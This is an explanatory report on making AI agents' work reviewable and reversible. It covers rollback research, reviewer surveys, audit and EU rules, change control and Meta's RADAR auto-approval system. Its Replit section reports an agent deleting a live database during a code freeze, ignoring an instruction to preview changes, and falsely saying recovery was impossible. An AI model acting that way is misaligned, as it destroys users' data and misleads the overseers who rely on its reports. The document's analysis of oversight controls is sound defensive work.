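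The test in step 4 can miss a problem if the imitation database lacks the data that would reveal it. If it has only Chicago addresses, no postcode starts with zero, so the shop's agent can turn the postcodes into numbers and back into text without losing anything, and the test passes. In the real database, some postcodes do start with zero, and the reversing command wouldn't restore the zeros lost in the conversion.

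GoEX offers a more reliable option, in which the database treats the change as provisional until the user confirms it, but other users may have to wait. For files, GoEX uses Git, a standard tool for storing old versions.

Actions on web services such as Slack are harder to undo, because GoEX can't restore the services' internal state. Instead, GoEX keeps a table of actions and the commands that reverse them. If an action isn't in the table, a model suggests a command, and GoEX records whether it worked, so the model should be wrong at most once. Some actions, such as sending an email, have no reversing command, so GoEX limits the possible damage by giving the agent only the passwords and keys for services that the user's request mentions. For example, a request to send a Slack message doesn't give the agent access to the user's bank.

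### How often recovery works

The GoEX paper describes a design but doesn't measure how often its undo commands work. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, finds that few systems support rollback and that researchers rarely measure it. Some recent systems do have measured results.

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves a snapshot of the agent's workspace files and context (the text the model has to work with) at each of the agent's decisions. If the agent gets stuck, it chooses an earlier snapshot, writes a note about what went wrong, and continues from there.

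The researchers took 50 runs in which an agent using GPT-5.4 had failed the same requirement five times in a row. The agent completed 8% of the tasks when it kept trying from that point, and 30% with AgentRewind. On a full set of 82 engineering tasks, the success rate rose from 62.2% to 87.8%. Restoring the context but not the files lowered the rate to 43.9%, probably because the agent was then wrong about what its workspace contained.

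These results depended on an automatic checker that showed the agent which requirement it had failed. Most office work has no such checker, and an undetected mistake gives the agent no reason to go back. AgentRewind also can't undo anything outside the workspace, such as a message or a payment.

Cordon uses staged execution. The agent changes a private copy of the files, and outgoing messages wait in an outbox. Cordon checks the combined effects against a set of rules before it releases any of them. In the outage example, it can detect that the chat message came from a log containing a secret. Staging keeps the agent's steps small, but each decision covers a larger batch of them.

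Chen and colleagues tested recovery in 15 trials based on five prepared failures. The task could continue in all 15 after a rollback with Cordon, but in none after Git's ordinary restore command, because that command left behind new files that Git wasn't tracking. A more thorough cleanup with Git succeeded in 12 trials but didn't restore changed file permissions. A standard undo command can therefore leave much of a mistake in place, even when the mistake only affects files on one computer.

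Compensating actions are the main option for effects that have already left the computer. According to *POLAR* (2026), a system called SagaLLM prepares them when it plans a task and runs them in reverse order if something fails. To do this properly, an agent needs to know which of its actions took effect. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when an agent doesn't know this because an action, such as a payment, went through but the confirmation never arrived.

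Agents completed 83.5% of the tasks when nothing went wrong. When a confirmation went missing, they recovered in only 46.7% of the cases they could otherwise complete. Agents that simply retried produced a duplicate effect, such as a second charge, in 53.3% of trials. The models were small, but commercial models showed the same gap between ordinary performance and recovery.

The agent attached a unique label to each request so that the service could recognise a repeat and ignore it. This raised recovery from 40% to 100% for subscription renewals and from 65% to 100% for wire transfers, but only three of the 12 tested services recognised the labels. The result should apply well outside software, since any agent that pays bills or places orders can lose a confirmation.

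### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with Replit's AI agent. Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database*, reports that the agent deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the program. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a University of Alicante blog post, quotes a report that the database contained executives' contact details and that Lemkin had been working with the agent for nine days.

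According to SFist (2025), the agent called its actions a "catastrophic failure of judgment" and wrote that it had "panicked" and had ignored an instruction to show all proposed changes before making them. Such statements are poor evidence of why the agent deleted the data, because a language model can write a plausible confession whatever the cause. An agent can ignore an instruction to show its changes first, but a permission prompt doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation, because a program holds each command until the user approves it.

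The agent also misinformed Lemkin about recovery. In posts quoted by LatestLY, Lemkin wrote that Replit had said a rollback was impossible because all versions of the database were gone. Lemkin then found that "the rollback did work". The Stack points out that Replit had already stated in its introductory documentation that a rollback would restore database changes.

The data were recoverable, but for a time Lemkin believed they were not. If he had kept believing the agent's answer, the undo feature would have been useless. The people responsible for an agent should therefore know how to restore data without asking the agent, and should test the procedure before they need it.

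Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced improvements to the rollback feature. Replit also began separating the agent's development database from the live one. This limits the damage an agent can do, because an agent that can reach only the development database can't delete customers' data.

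## Surveys and reviewers' ratings

Researchers also ask reviewers directly whether a change was hard to follow, because logs don't record this. The surveys and ratings address all five properties, but mainly batch size and legibility. Nearly all the respondents work in software. They can report only the difficulties they noticed, so their answers leave out any errors they missed.

### What reviewers say makes a change reviewable

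Ram and colleagues defined reviewability in three stages. They began with 22 academic papers and 21 guides, blog posts and similar documents. From these 43 sources they drew ten themes that might affect reviewability: the change's description, the number of changed lines, the number of files and packages affected, code quality, style, commit history, whether the change mixes several issues, its type, how active the changed part of the program is, and tests.

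They then interviewed ten developers, from companies such as Microsoft and Google and from the open-source Spring Framework. Each developer first reviewed real pull requests from Mockito, a tool for testing Java programs. Three factors stood out:

- **Size.** Nearly everyone found smaller changes easier to review. Two Google engineers gave a rule of thumb of at most 250 lines. One Spring developer objected that some features need a lot of code, and preferred to count how much functionality a change adds.
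- **Description.** Nine of the ten wanted to know why the author had made the change. The tenth relied on the code itself, because "the code cannot lie and users do lie".
- **Commit history.** The developers disliked uninformative labels such as "Fix typo", and most preferred one clean commit to a series of small ones.

The preference for a single commit is some evidence against dividing work very finely. But one developer reviewing a large pull request found its small, focused commits extremely helpful, so small steps seem to help when each makes sense by itself. Six commits named after the steps of the shop's migration would probably help a reviewer, while 60 commits that include every failed attempt would not.

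Ram and colleagues were surprised by how little tests mattered for understanding a change. Nine of the ten developers only checked quickly whether a change included tests, and they could usually understand it without them. But all ten said that tests affected whether they accepted the change.

The other surprise was that reviewability was only weakly connected to acceptance. Developers at companies usually treated a poor description or a messy history as fixable, so they sent the change back to its author and accepted it later. One open-source developer, though, would discard a change that seemed likely to need three or four rounds of review. This finding comes from what ten people said they do, and Ram and colleagues didn't compare reviewability ratings with actual decisions.

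### Rating changes with stars

For the last stage, Ram and colleagues built a tool that asked reviewers for feedback on a change they had just reviewed. Reviewers rated the change's reviewability from one to five stars, recorded how long the review had taken, and wrote what was good and what the author could improve. Thirty-five reviewers from nine projects rated 98 changes.

The researchers then scored each change +1, 0 or −1 on each theme, using the reviewer's feedback, the review comments and the change itself. For size, a change scored +1 if it was no larger than the median, −1 if it was in the largest quarter, and 0 otherwise. They linked these scores to the star ratings in a diagram.

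Small changes and well-described changes mostly had four or five stars, though one small change without a description had only one star. Most changes lacked tests, but most of those still had high ratings. Complaints about commit history were not associated with low ratings overall, so the ratings support only two of the three factors from the interviews.

Even this support is weak. For most themes, changes with a good score had four or five stars, perhaps because reviewers rated most changes highly. Suppose that 80 of the 98 changes had four or five stars. About 82% of small changes would then have them even if size made no difference. To show that size matters, the researchers would have to compare how often small and large changes got four or five stars. Each reviewer also rated fewer than three changes on average, so it is hard to tell whether a high rating reflects an easy change or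 a generous reviewer.

A more basic problem is that a star rating measures how easy a review felt, not whether it succeeded. Suppose one reviewer misses the numeric postcode in the shop's ten-line change and approves it within a minute. They might well give it five stars. A second reviewer suspects a problem, looks up how postcodes work and finds the error, but gives three stars because this took effort. The failed review would then have the higher rating. Stars can reasonably measure effort, but researchers also need to measure how many errors reviewers find, for example by planting some.

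### Care over code and care over actions

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of the respondents, 55% found large or multi-file changes hard to review, and 51% found it hard to spot problems in plausible-looking code. Only 2% said agents' code was generally not challenging to review. Most (69%) agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with the amount of code agents write, and half said they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

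Wu and colleagues also asked developers how closely they looked at seven types of action before approving them, such as running destructive commands or reading files that contain secrets. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others.

This six-point difference could easily be due to chance. With groups of about 100 people, the true difference could be anything from about 19 points lower for careful code reviewers to 7 points higher, so the survey doesn't rule out a link between the two habits. It shows that many people who read code carefully still approve some actions without looking closely, which can be sensible for a familiar, harmless command.

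Developers who inspected diffs, which show changed lines, were more careful about four of the seven types of action. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check before they approve. If so, previewing what a command will change might also help. But people who read diffs may simply be more careful in general.

Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who give agents more freedom may also see more go wrong, so the gap doesn't show that learning about incidents makes people careless. Only 20% of all respondents logged or audited agents' actions, so few seem to make up for quick approvals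 by checking afterwards.

Developers answered an open-ended question about what would make them give agents more autonomy. Of the 175 usable answers, 66% mentioned reliability, 35% mentioned seeing what the agent was doing and why, 34% mentioned limits on what it could do, and 19% mentioned ways to undo or contain mistakes. Developers may value reversibility less than the other three, or they may take it for granted because they already keep old versions of their code. Answers to open-ended questions show what comes to mind first, which may differ from what matters most to developers.

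Researchers who run surveys about AI now also have to exclude answers written by AI. Wu and colleagues rejected one submission with an answer that began "A strong survey response would be:". They removed 251 others because people had finished suspiciously fast, and kept 203 of the 583 they received.

### Which strategies developers find helpful

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) is a study of one large software company. The researchers interviewed 24 developers, most of whom had heavy review loads, and then surveyed a random sample of developers who had recently commented on code. They received 2,590 usable responses, from about 9% of the people they emailed.

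Almost half of respondents (47%) said the pull requests they reviewed were too large at least half the time. Compared with before AI-assisted coding, 60% saw this problem more often and 13% less often.

The answers about legibility were mixed. Descriptions lacked necessary context less often than before according to 47% of respondents, and more often according to 20%. But 49% said that authors were more often unable to explain or justify a change, while 26% said this happened less often. AI tools may be writing fuller descriptions for authors who understand their own changes less well, which would give reviewers more to read but make it harder to get their questions answered.

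Most respondents (82%) had used AI to help them review code. They generally thought it had improved their reviews, with 78% reporting better quality and 68% greater speed. But people who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with the volume of changes than those who didn't. Newman and colleagues think that heavy workloads may lead people to adopt AI review. The same people might be even further behind without it, so the result doesn't show that AI review is useless, but it does suggest that AI review alone hasn't solved the problem.

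The survey also asked which strategies helped most with the challenges of review. The table shows the five most popular of the 14 strategies, along with size limits.

| Strategy | Had used it or seen it used | Put it in their top two |
|---|---|---|
| Authors review their own change before submitting it, by hand or with AI | 41% | 27% |
| Authors explain what they intended and decided | 36% | 26% |
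| The team documents unwritten knowledge about the code | 40% | 19% |
| Managers encourage or reward review | 27% | 16% |
| Authors request review only when a change is ready | 41% | 15% |
| The team blocks changes above a certain size or complexity | 18% | 11% |

Reviewers seem to prefer better preparation by authors to strict limits on batch size. But only 18% had used such limits or seen them used, so the low ranking may partly reflect unfamiliarity. Some votes must also be guesses, because almost everyone chose two strategies, although 13% had said their teams used none. Reviewers might also like self-review mainly because it moves work from them to the author. Newman and colleagues acknowledge that a strategy people call helpful may not improve the results of review.

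The answers also depend on who is asked. Interviewees said that authors repeated mistakes and failed to address comments more often than before, but survey respondents said that both had become less common. Most of the interviewees were among the company's busiest reviewers, and many worked with older code that AI tools handle badly. Interviews alone would have made these problems look more widespread.

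### What counts as enough evidence

Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, asked 239 practitioners from 31 countries the same questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests.

| Answer | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Mainly approves once tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Mainly approves after reasoning through the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
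| Blocks the change if part of it remains uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Stops reviewing if it is unclear who owns the change | 14.6% | 29.3% |

Respondents were more likely to run or inspect tests when AI had written the change (65%, compared with 52%), but less likely to treat the tests as sufficient. This makes sense if the AI also wrote the tests, because they can contain the same mistake as the code. If the shop's agent treats postcodes as numbers, it might write a test that expects 2139, and the faulty migration would pass.

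Reasoning through the critical cases avoids this problem but takes more effort. About 21% of respondents would rewrite some of the logic in an AI-written change to check it, compared with 11% for a human-written one. An agent saves less time if reviewers have to redo part of its work to check it.

Respondents were more likely to consider size when deciding how far to trust an AI-written change (58%) than a human-written one (45%). But they weren't more likely to ask for a series of smaller pull requests. The biggest increase was in requests for a summary of which parts AI had generated and which a person had edited, from 12% to 36%. Reviewers can use such a summary to decide where to look, but it doesn't show whether anyone has checked the code.

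The survey's design may exaggerate these differences. Each question about human-written changes appeared directly above the same question about AI-written ones, which could encourage contrasting answers. Even so, about half the respondents gave the same main reason for approving both kinds of change.

### The DORA surveys

DORA, a research programme at Google, regularly surveys people who work in software. *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey with nearly 5,000 responses. Respondents report how they work and how well their teams perform, for example how often they release software and how often a release causes a failure. The researchers then use statistical models to estimate how working practices relate to performance.

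The 2025 report gives these estimates in standard deviations, a measure of how much answers typically vary. If the estimated effect of AI use on throughput were 0.1, a team whose AI use was one standard deviation above average would be expected to have throughput 0.1 standard deviations above average, which would put an otherwise typical team at about the 54th percentile instead of the 50th. DORA's lead, Nathen Harvey, told TechTarget that the improvements were real but not huge.

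These estimates describe associations between answers that often come from the same person. Someone who is happy at work may rate both the tools and the team favourably. The models can adjust only for differences that the questionnaire covers.

The estimates have also changed over time. In DORA's 2024 results, a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with 1.5% lower throughput and 7.2% lower stability, according to the *AI Impact Brief*, a page from DX Coach, which sells coaching to software teams. *DORA 2025* (Harvey, 2025) reports that AI adoption was associated with higher throughput in 2025, but often still with lower stability. Better tools and more experience could explain the change in throughput, or the difference could be in who responded.

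According to DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026), DORA's May 2026 report on the financial return from AI describes a dip in productivity during the first one to three months, followed by a rise. The same team could therefore report a loss in one survey and a gain in the next.

*AI doesn't fix your engineering org. It amplifies whatever's already there* (Sev, 2026) summarises DORA's 2025 report as finding that teams working in small batches have less friction and better product performance. This doesn't show that reviewers find more errors in small batches, because small releases also make faults easier to trace afterwards, and teams disciplined enough to keep batches small may test their work better.

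In *Accelerate* (2018), which reports older DORA research, Forsgren, Humble and Kim found that teams needing approval from outside the team, such as from a manager or a committee, released software more slowly and less often, and took longer to recover from failures. Their changes failed about as often as other teams'. Outsiders may not know the code well enough to find its errors. Or companies may require outside approval mainly for risky systems, which might have failed more often without it.

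### Comparing what people say with what they do

Surveys agree with experiments on some points. Reviewers say that large changes are harder to review, and Baum and colleagues found lower detection rates in larger changes, although those changes differed in other ways too. Ram's interviewees said they could understand a change without its tests, and in the experiment by Spadini and colleagues, reviewers who also had the tests found no more errors in the main code than those who didn't.

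But reviewers don't always find more errors in the changes they prefer. In the experiment by di Biase and colleagues, reviewers rated the split change as better organised but found about as many errors in the combined one. A survey would probably have favoured the split change.

People who say they are stricter with AI-written code may not be stricter in practice. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 65% of respondents said they initially trusted AI-written changes less than human-written ones. The paper also describes an experiment in which Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers to accept or reject a proposed revision labelled as the work of a person or an AI system. The label had no statistically supported effect, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. The experiment tested only a label on a single revision, while real reviewers may also know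 the author and the project.

The gap between what developers report and what they do may be larger for approvals of single actions. For each of the seven types of action in the survey by Wu and colleagues, between 21% and 36% of developers said they often approved it without close review. In Anthropic's study, 86% of paid testers approved a planted command that was obviously dangerous. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the testers had less at stake and one approval doesn't show a habit. Still, developers may well underestimate how often they approve actions without reading them.

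Surveys can even disagree with records about things that are easy to count. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 people, run by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering leaders, and sponsored by CodeRabbit, an AI review company. In it, 67% said that pull requests had grown, but in the Jellyfish data the average size didn't change significantly after firms adopted agents. Figures from another vendor did show a large increase. People may remember a few enormous pull requests better than many ordinary ones, or the survey may have covered different companies.

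Surveys are more useful for things that leave no record, such as how well a reviewer understood the code. A log would show only that the reviewer approved it. In the LeadDev survey, 82% of respondents said that developers still manually reviewed most or all AI-generated code before merging it, but 58% said that reviewers understood the intent without understanding every detail.

People's opinions can also suggest what to test. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, used blog posts and online discussions to build a theory with 67 hypothesized relationships. They did this partly because their analysis of GitHub records gave unstable answers. Agents' changes received either more or less independent review than people's changes, depending on whether the developer who started the agent counted as an independent reviewer. A survey could ask these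 developers whether they had checked the code.

Surveys alone can't establish a detection rate because respondents don't know what they missed, and the experiments with AI-generated work showed that reviewers' confidence is a poor substitute for that knowledge. Employers often lack this information too. According to Kerner, only 22% of respondents said their organisations tracked defects that got past review and testing, and 24% said they tracked no review metrics. At most of these organisations, developers who say that a strategy has improved review have no count of missed errors to compare with their impression.

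## Audit rules, change control and reports from companies

Since 2004, regulators of financial audits have used a written test, rather than reviewers' impressions, to decide whether work is easy enough to check. Administrative law, the EU's AI Act and IT departments' change-control procedures deal with related problems, and Meta has reported what happened when it let some code changes skip human review. The audit and legal rules mainly concern legibility and granularity, because they specify what a record has to contain. Change control and Meta's report are more relevant to reversibility and ease of verification.

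### The experienced-auditor test

Auditors of company accounts keep notes, called working papers or audit documentation, that describe each check and its result. In the US, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's *AS 1215* requires these notes to let an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the job understand what the audit team did, what evidence it obtained and what it concluded. That auditor must also be able to tell who did the work, who reviewed it, and when. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 230* (2023), the Irish version of an international standard, has nearly the same test.

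The PCAOB took the idea from US government auditing, where experienced auditors had long reviewed audits they had not worked on. The background notes to the PCAOB's original rule, *Auditing Standard No. 3*, discuss the test under the heading "Reviewability Standard".

Both conditions on the reader matter. Someone who attended the meetings can fill gaps in the notes from memory, so their finding the notes clear means little. But notes that a beginner could follow would be far too long. Some commenters on the draft rule argued that only a senior partner could understand everything in an audit file. The PCAOB instead chose a reader with a reasonable understanding of auditing who has studied the company's industry. For the shop's address migration, the equivalent reader would be a developer who knows databases and online shops but hasn't watched the agent work or asked it any questions.

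Several of the detailed rules would apply to an agent's work with little change:

| Audit rule | Equivalent for the shop's agent |
|---|---|
| Identify the items tested, for example every 40th invoice from number 452 | Say which customers' addresses the agent compared |
| Keep significant evidence that contradicts the conclusion | Report a test that failed, and how the agent resolved it |
| Don't rely on spoken explanation alone | Save the test result instead of describing it in a chat |
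| List the significant findings in one document, with references to the evidence | Write a short report that links to the commands and their results |
| Delete nothing after the file is complete, and date and sign any additions | Store the log where the agent can't edit it |

The first rule lets a reviewer repeat a check. Suppose the shop has 60,000 customers and the agent reports that it compared 200 addresses with the old text and found no differences. The reviewer can't tell whether this is true or whether the sample was good. If the agent instead reports that it compared the address of every 300th customer, starting with number 17, the reviewer can run the same comparison in seconds and see whether any of those customers live in Massachusetts.

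The rule on spoken explanations was more controversial. The PCAOB first proposed to borrow a provision of California law that presumes undocumented work wasn't done unless the auditor can prove otherwise. It dropped the presumption after critics worried about how courts would use it. But an auditor who didn't document the work still needs "persuasive other evidence", and a spoken explanation alone doesn't qualify. The case for applying this rule to agents is even stronger, because a language model can write a plausible account of something it never did, while an auditor at least remembers doing the work.

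Critics also feared that auditors would have to write down every conversation and passing thought, which would add paperwork without improving audits. The final rule therefore exempts interim conclusions, and IAASA exempts superseded drafts and notes of preliminary thinking. An agent could likewise leave its false starts out of the record it gives the reviewer. A company should still keep the full log separately, because otherwise the agent alone decides which of its failures were unimportant.

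Supervisors use the notes to review the work before release, and investigators can use them later. Under the PCAOB rule, supervisors must finish their review before the auditor's report comes out. The audit firm then has 14 days to assemble the final file, down from 45 in the original rule, and must keep it for seven years. IAASA, which allows 60 days, warns that notes written after the work are likely to be less accurate than those written during it. Agents can easily avoid this problem, because a program can log each action as it happens.

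The test covers only whether a reader can understand the work, not whether they would find its errors. The PCAOB gave reasons to expect that better notes would improve audits, such as less time spent on unreliable spoken explanations, but it gave no measurements. The test is still more precise than asking whether a log is "clear", because it specifies who the reader is and what they must be able to work out.

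### Recording the whole decision process

Audit notes mainly record the auditor's own work. Cobbe and colleagues want organisations that use automated decisions to keep much broader records, starting before anyone builds the system. Their idea of reviewability comes from English administrative law, which governs decisions by public bodies. A court that reviews such a decision asks whether the decision maker followed a proper process, for example by considering all the relevant information, ignoring irrelevant information and avoiding any appearance of bias. The court generally doesn't ask whether it would have decided the same way. Public bodies have no general duty to give reasons for their decisions.

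Cobbe and colleagues apply this approach, though not the legal standards themselves, to automated decisions in companies as well as government. They divide the process into four stages. The right-hand column shows what a university might record if it used an AI system to rank applicants.

| Stage | Steps | Example of a useful record |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Problem definition, impact assessment, procurement | Why the university wanted a ranking |
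| Model building | Data collection, pre-processing, training, testing | Why the developers used school grades to stand for ability |
| Decision-making | Deployment, use, consequences | What the admissions staff saw, and when they overruled the ranking |
| Investigation | Audit, disclosure | What an audit found, and what the university changed |

An explanation of the model would cover only a small part of this. It might show that an applicant ranked low because of poor grades, but not why someone chose grades as the measure, whether staff ever disagreed with the ranking, or whether the university had a good reason to rank applicants by computer at all. Cobbe and colleagues argue that problems often start in such choices and not in the model. They also object that explanations leave it to the people affected to understand and challenge a system they often had no real choice about. Fok and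 Weld consider explanations useful when they let someone verify the answer, but even such an explanation could miss a fault in how the organisation used that answer.

This matters for agents because an agent's log usually starts when the agent does. If someone at the shop chose the Chicago test addresses two years ago, the log of 600 actions shows only that the tests passed. A reviewer also needs to know what the tests cover, and that information comes from before the log starts.

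Cobbe and colleagues also insist on records of what people actually do, since this often differs from the official procedure. The university's rules might require staff to consider each ranking, while the records show that staff confirmed most within four seconds.

They ask organisations for information that is relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to whoever will use it, not for a record of everything. A regulator and a rejected applicant may need different records of the same decision. A large log can also be a privacy risk. If the shop's agent logged every address it converted, the shop would have a second copy of the customer file to protect.

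The framework is a way of deciding what to record. Cobbe and colleagues didn't test whether reviewers find more faults when they have these records. The framework may well help a court or regulator more than someone who has to approve an agent's work the same day, because most of the records concern choices that rarely change. The shop could describe its test data once, and the reviewer of each change could refer to that description.

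### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires some record-keeping, but only for AI systems that it classifies as high-risk, such as those used in recruitment and credit scoring. Ordinary software work such as the shop's migration would not normally count as high-risk.

*Article 12*, the record-keeping provision reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and major modifications, and monitor the system in use. The provision sets minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. These logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. Organisations that use high-risk systems must keep the logs for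 at least six months, according to *Record-Keeping*, compliance notes from the company BAUER GROUP.

The Act says what the logs are for, but Article 12 doesn't specify who must be able to understand them, as audit rules do with the experienced auditor. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that typical logs, which record inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors, are not enough when people and AI systems share the work. Many serious failures come from confusion over who was responsible for what, or from oversight that nobody exercised. A complete log of an agent's tool calls might not show that two managers each thought the other had checked the result.

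Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of the tendency to trust them too much, override their output and stop them. For remote biometric identification, two people generally have to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. These rules give people the means to intervene but set no minimum detection rate. Most of the testers in Anthropic's study did not intervene, although they could have.

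None of these duties applies yet. A law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026 according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), postponed them. The European Union has set these dates:

| Systems | Date |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products listed in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
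| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

Other systems in use before the first two dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. The delay was partly because the technical standards, which would tell developers in detail how to comply, weren't ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and the rest as still in development. It is therefore too early to look for any effect of the Act on how well people oversee AI systems.

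### How change control works

Laws and audit rules specify what records to keep, while change control determines who has to approve a change before it takes effect. IT departments commonly sort changes into three categories from ITIL, a widely used guide to running IT services.

| Category | Who approves it | Example from the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Standard change | Someone approves the procedure once, and staff can then repeat it | Adding a new delivery region from a template |
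| Normal change | Someone assesses each change before it goes ahead | Moving addresses into new columns |
| Emergency change | A few people approve it quickly, and the full paperwork follows | Repairing the checkout during an outage |

Standard changes save effort by moving review from each change to the procedure. Suppose a team makes the same kind of change 500 times a year, and a reviewer needs 12 minutes to start each review. Just starting the reviews would take 100 hours a year. Replacing them with one ten-hour review of the procedure would save at least 90 hours. But an error in the procedure could recur in all 500 changes.

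Approving a procedure in advance works only if the procedure determines the result. A template that fills in a region's name and delivery price does the same thing every time. An agent that follows written instructions may write different code each time, so approving the instructions doesn't approve the code. A company could still approve the instructions in advance, but it would need some check on each result.

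A rollback plan describes how to undo a change, who can do it, how long it will take and what problems should trigger it. When the shop starts reading addresses from the new columns, the plan might be to switch back to the old column if more parcels than usual go missing. Deleting the old column takes one short command, but undoing the deletion means restoring a backup and then recovering the orders placed since that backup. Writing the plan lets reviewers see this difference before they approve a change. This suggests that the length of a change is a poor guide to how much review it needs.

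Separation of duties means that nobody can be the only person to approve their own change. This guards against fraud as well as mistakes. For example, someone who maintains payroll software shouldn't be able to alter their own pay and release the change alone. Likewise, an agent that writes code shouldn't be able to approve it, weaken the tests it has to pass or extend its own permissions. A second copy of the same model gives less protection than a second person, because both copies may make the same mistake, such as treating postcodes as numbers.

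More approval isn't always better, and the older DORA surveys suggested this about approval from outside the team. The categories are useful mainly because they let a company require less approval for some changes and spend the time saved on others.

### How Meta's RADAR decides what to approve

Meta has applied this idea to code on a very large scale. Its RADAR system approves some diffs without a human reviewer and sends the rest to people (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026, *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*).

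Meta built it because code was arriving faster than people could review it. In a year, the number of significant lines in each diff that people landed (merged into the shared code) rose by 105.9%. Diffs per developer rose by 51%, and Meta attributes more than 80% of that increase to AI agents. If both figures describe the same diffs, each developer produced about three times as many lines as a year earlier. The share of diffs reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands waiting for review. Diffs at Meta clearly got larger, unlike the average pull request in the Jellyfish data.

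A diff has to get through several stages. The first is *eligibility*, which depends on where the diff came from:

| Source | What makes it eligible | Risk score needed | Does AI review each diff? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program that makes a fixed type of edit | Someone has approved the program | None | No |
| A program that uses a language model to make edits | Someone has reviewed its set-up | Varies | Yes |
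| RACER, Meta's coding agent | Its instructions for that task have a clean record | Lowest-risk 20%, or 50% for trusted tasks | Yes |
| A person | The author has a suitable role and helps respond to failures | Lowest-risk 5% by default | Yes |

The first row is a standard change in the ITIL sense, and the second and third show how Meta handles variation in AI output. RACER works from sets of instructions called runbooks, each for one kind of task, such as removing unused code. A runbook qualifies only if its diffs have caused no production incidents (failures in the live service) in the past 60 days, people have seldom reverted or rejected them, and enough of them have landed to judge. RADAR would block a runbook with a history of reverts even if its edits were identical to those of a runbook that qualified.

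A runbook can have a clean record and still be faulty. One that causes an incident once in every 100 diffs has about a 5% chance of landing 300 diffs without an incident. Meta therefore also limits how many diffs each runbook can submit, from 10 to 2,000 a day. At the upper limit, that faulty runbook would cause about 20 incidents a day until someone stopped it, so it matters that new runbooks start with a low limit.

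Some code is never eligible, including open-source code, code that needs extra reviews, and code covered by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the financial reporting law that also led to the PCAOB's documentation rule. RADAR also blocks runbooks with "test" in their names, so that agents can't change the systems that check their work without a person reviewing the change.

The second stage is the *risk score*. A machine-learning model predicts how likely each diff is to cause trouble, mainly a production incident, and Meta expresses the result as a percentile. At a threshold of P20, only the 20% of diffs with the lowest predicted risk can continue, and at P50 the lowest 50% can, so a higher threshold is more permissive.

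In the third stage, *AI review*, a language model reads the diff and classifies each change as safe or risky. Safe types include formatting, comments, added tests and the removal of unused code. Risky types include logic errors, security flaws and large structural changes. The model can approve a diff automatically only if it classifies every change as safe and rates its confidence at 8 or more out of 10. A single risky change sends the whole diff to a person. People who design agents therefore have a practical reason to keep each diff to one purpose, since a bug fix in a routine clean-up would delay the clean-up.

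The fourth stage is *deterministic checks*, such as builds and tests, which apply fixed rules instead of a model's judgement. A bot's diff that passes every check lands after a delay, during which a person can still reject it. A human author whose diff passes the first set of checks can land it at once and have someone review it afterwards. If the diff also meets stricter criteria, nobody has to review it. Reviewing after landing is reasonable only if Meta can easily undo the change. Its engineers release changes gradually and monitor them so that they can roll back quickly.

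RADAR might miss the shop's numeric postcode. Adding three unused columns is unlikely to cause an outage, so the risk score would probably be low, and the definition might look harmless to a language model. A system that predicts incidents is less useful against errors that damage data without anyone noticing.

### What changing the risk threshold did

Meta raised the threshold from P25 to P50, which doubled the share of diffs that could pass the risk stage. Afterwards, RADAR approved 60.31% of eligible diffs. The approval rate can exceed 50% because some diffs don't need a score. For example, one part of the company has in effect switched off the score for bots' diffs and relies on AI review instead. Of the diffs that went through the first set of checks for human authors, 26.31% passed.

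Adams and colleagues conclude that the change let more diffs through without making the code less safe. They may be right, but they don't give the approval rates from before the change, so readers can't tell from their figures how much difference it made. Meta was also adding new sources of diffs and adjusting other rules.

The evidence on safety has the same gap, because the published revert and incident rates combine diffs from before and after the change. Suppose RADAR had reviewed 500,000 diffs under the old threshold, with 5 incidents, and 35,000 under the new one, also with 5. The incident rate would have risen about fourteenfold, but the combined rate would still be below 1 in 50,000. Separate rates for the diffs between the 25th and 50th percentiles, which the new threshold let in, would show directly whether the change affected safety.

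### Why the safety comparison is weak

RADAR reviewed 535,290 diffs and landed 331,720 of them (62%). At its peak, it reviewed about 25,000 a day. A person spending five minutes on each landed diff would have needed about 15 working years. Diffs that RADAR reviewed had one third the revert rate of other diffs and one fiftieth the rate of production incidents.

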